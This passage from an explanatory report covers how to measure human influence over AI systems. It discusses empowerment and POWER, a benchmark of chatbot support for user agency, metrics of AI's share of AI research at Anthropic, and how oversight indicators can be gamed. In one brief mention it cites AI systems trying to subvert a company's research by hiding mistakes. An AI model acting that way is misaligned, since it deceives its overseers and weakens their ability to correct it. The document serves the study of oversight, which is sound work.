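Information theory provides a more exact definition of influence. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues defined an agent's empowerment as the maximum mutual information between its actions and later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is the action and S is the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning which action the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. If each action always leads to one particular state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

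Suppose an office manager chooses one of four suppliers every working day, and each would deliver something different. Her choice has four possible results, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. The company then puts an AI purchasing system between her and the suppliers. If the system treats the suppliers as two interchangeable pairs and always orders from the same one in each pair, her choice has only two possible results and she has 1 bit. If it orders from the same supplier whatever she picks, she has 0 bits. The log records about 250 of her choices a year in all three cases.

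Influence also falls quickly when a system is unreliable. Suppose the manager chooses between two suppliers, and the system follows her choice nine times in ten and uses the other supplier otherwise. She then has about 0.53 bits of influence, just over half of what she would have if the system always followed her choice.

An analyst could easily misjudge her influence if she estimated it from past orders. If she usually requests the supplier that the system would have used anyway, her requests will closely match the deliveries even though she changes nothing. To measure her influence, someone would have to vary her requests at random and see whether the deliveries changed with them.

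Alex Turner and colleagues define a related quantity, POWER, as the average value an agent could obtain across many possible goals if it pursued each one as well as possible. The full definition covers a sequence of future states, but a single choice is enough to show how it differs from empowerment. Suppose each supplier's delivery is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the manager, depending on what she needs. The best of n deliveries is then worth n/(n + 1) on average.

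| What the purchasing system does | Distinct results | Empowerment | Average value of the best available result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every choice | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Treats the suppliers as two pairs | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Always uses one supplier | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

When the manager has no choice left, her empowerment is zero, but the average value is still 0.50 because the one supplier sometimes suits her. If the system always picks a supplier that is excellent for nearly everything she might need, the average value could be close to 1 while her empowerment is still zero. The two measures therefore differ when people get what they want but have no say, a case that also divides people who worry about gradual disempowerment from some of their critics. Empowerment is the better measure for someone who cares about influence for its own sake, and POWER is better for someone who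 cares mainly about whether people's goals are met.

### Control that people don't understand

Both measures can count influence that people are unable to use. In the forum post's example, someone who receives a remote control to the universe but doesn't know what the buttons do isn't particularly empowered. Formally, that person could have an enormous number of bits. An office manager would have the same problem if her system always ordered from the supplier she had not chosen. With two suppliers, she would have a full bit of empowerment because her choice determines the delivery perfectly, but she would get the wrong delivery every day until she worked out the pattern.

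A commenter argues that someone who programs sound waves directly can in principle produce any sound, which a pianist cannot, yet most people would find the piano far more empowering because its few dozen keys suit human hands and ears. The commenter suspects that as AI does more work, designers will increasingly build interfaces for AI instead of people, and people could then keep formal access to a system they had no practical way to operate. Detecting this would require a test of understanding alongside any measure of empowerment.

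Bits also don't measure how much a choice matters. A choice among four paint colours counts as 2 bits, while a president's choice between war and peace counts as 1.

Adding up influence across a society is harder still. In an election between two candidates, several million voters together can determine 1 bit, but each voter has almost no influence because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. A person-by-person measure would therefore give nearly the same result for a healthy democracy and a rigged election. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a deeper problem, which is that humanity as a whole has no central authority or explicit objectives, and its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and institutions. The paper therefore treats control at that scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape the future. That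 definition is reasonable, but the formula for empowerment requires a list of available actions, and nobody has one for humanity, so for now formal empowerment is more useful for studying one person and one system than a country.

### Estimates for AI agents and chatbots

Recent work on estimating empowerment measures how much influence AI agents have, not how much people have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for agents that read and write text. Simple counting fails for text because the same situation can be described in many ways. The method converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, then estimates how much the agent's action helps to predict what it will observe later. It uses the actions the agent takes, so options the agent never tries don't count.

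They first tested the method on small puzzles where they could calculate empowerment exactly. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. Its empowerment was very low when immovable boxes confined it to two squares, higher when it had a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Across the puzzles, the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the exact calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents with more empowerment tended to earn higher rewards, in the puzzles and in more realistic tasks such as using websites.

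An agent's gain in influence does not necessarily mean a person has lost influence. If someone acts only through an agent, the information that passes from their instructions to the outcome can't exceed the information that passes from the agent's actions to the outcome. The agent's influence therefore limits how much influence the person can have through it. A more capable agent raises that limit, but whether the person benefits depends on how closely the agent follows instructions. Researchers could in principle apply the same method to the instructions, but they would need records of many similar situations in which people asked for different things.

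Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, approach the question from the chatbot's side. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action, and test chatbots for six behaviours that might support it:

- asking clarifying questions,
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values,
- correcting misinformation,
- leaving important decisions to the user,
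- encouraging learning,
- keeping social boundaries.

Language models wrote the 3,000 test messages, each from an imaginary user, and a language model marked the answers. In one test of learning, a student wants help understanding a result in statistics but asks not to be told the explanation. The chatbot starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the explanation anyway. In the tests of value manipulation, the user is willing to give up money for something odd they care about, such as palindromes, and the chatbot loses points if it steers them back towards the money.

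The 25 models gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single total score would have hidden an important weakness. More capable models did not consistently do better.

These scores measure how chatbots behave, not what happens to the people who use them. Some of the criteria are debatable. An experienced user may know that a question is ambiguous and prefer a quick best guess to a clarifying question, and someone who wants an AI companion may not feel that a refusal supports their agency. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge both cases, discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency, and call for randomised trials of whether the behaviours it scores help people.

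### AI's share of AI research

AI research is one of the few fields where companies already publish estimates of how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published research in one benchmark in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But it adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside companies.

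Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to supply that evidence. Some cover the extent of automation, such as the number of human researchers or the share of research spending that goes to computing. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. These include how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems are allowed to do without anyone's approval.

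None of the 14 metrics is reliable alone. If a company spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on researchers, computing's share of the total is 60%. If chips then become 50% more expensive and the company buys the same number, the share rises to 69%, although the same people are doing the same research. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For instance, a company should worry more if AI is taking part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers are also finding more defects in AI-generated work.

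The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it means AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. On the same scale, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

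The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate AI's contribution, or understate people's if records of the work leave out what they contributed in conversation. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for a moderate bias to explain. The definition is a bigger limitation, because a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. The 26% therefore measures how much work Anthropic has delegated but not how much influence its staff have given up. Bodkin and colleagues note that none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's published metrics measures whether staff understand the work. The closest is how often people step in, but they may do so because they found a mistake in the reasoning or merely because the program crashed.

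Outside evaluators have begun to check what companies report. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The estimate doesn't show whether researchers still direct the work, because a company could double its speed whether they were firmly in charge or barely following.

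According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But readers still can't check much of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

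### Whether people would game these indicators

Goodhart's law would apply to the new indicators once money or permission depended on them. A company could reduce its count of AI decisions by having somebody sign each one, as Cigna's doctors signed refusals, or by splitting a major purchase into many minor ones. A legislature could simplify its statutes by moving the complicated parts into regulations. A developer could train a chatbot to ask a clarifying question before every answer, which might raise its HumanAgencyBench score but irritate users. Even formal empowerment is easy to inflate by offering people more options with distinct but trivial results.

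Counting bad events can give a company a reason to look less hard for them. For example, one of Chan and colleagues' metrics is the number of times AI systems try to subvert a company's research, such as by hiding mistakes. A company that looks harder will find more attempts, so its figures will look worse.

Direct tests of people are harder to game, because the simplest way to catch planted errors is to read carefully. The tests still need upkeep, because screeners who have seen the same false images for years may recognise them, and research teams could rehearse for a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving teams too little notice to fill gaps in their understanding, and letting auditors depart from their planned questions when an answer sounds rehearsed.

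### Who would act on a bad result

When an airport screener fails a test, the authorities responsible for security can require that the screener be retrained or taken off the machine. No authority has a similar responsibility for most of Kulveit and colleagues' indicators. If the share of widely consumed content made by people fell from 80% to 40%, no existing body would have a duty to respond, and people would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

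AI research has obvious candidates, but they depend on companies for information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide one company with very poor oversight.

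Someone also has to decide in advance which result would trigger action. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a threshold at which its published metrics on automated research would lead to limits. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define useful red lines for this risk. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Comprehension audits avoid part of this problem because a failed audit automatically pauses the affected release. But a company that used them would have to accept delays that its competitors might not face.

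Kulveit and colleagues expect both firms and countries to face that pressure, so they think limits on AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. An accurate indicator could help countries coordinate by showing everyone the same problem, but ignoring the problem would still bring an advantage.

Organisations have a stronger reason to fix poor oversight when they lose money from it. A company that learns its reviewer misses 70% of bad invoices will want to fix the problem even if no regulator requires it, because the company is paying those invoices. An insurer whose reviewers wrongly refuse claims may save money by leaving things as they are, so someone else would have to run the test and have the power to act on the result.
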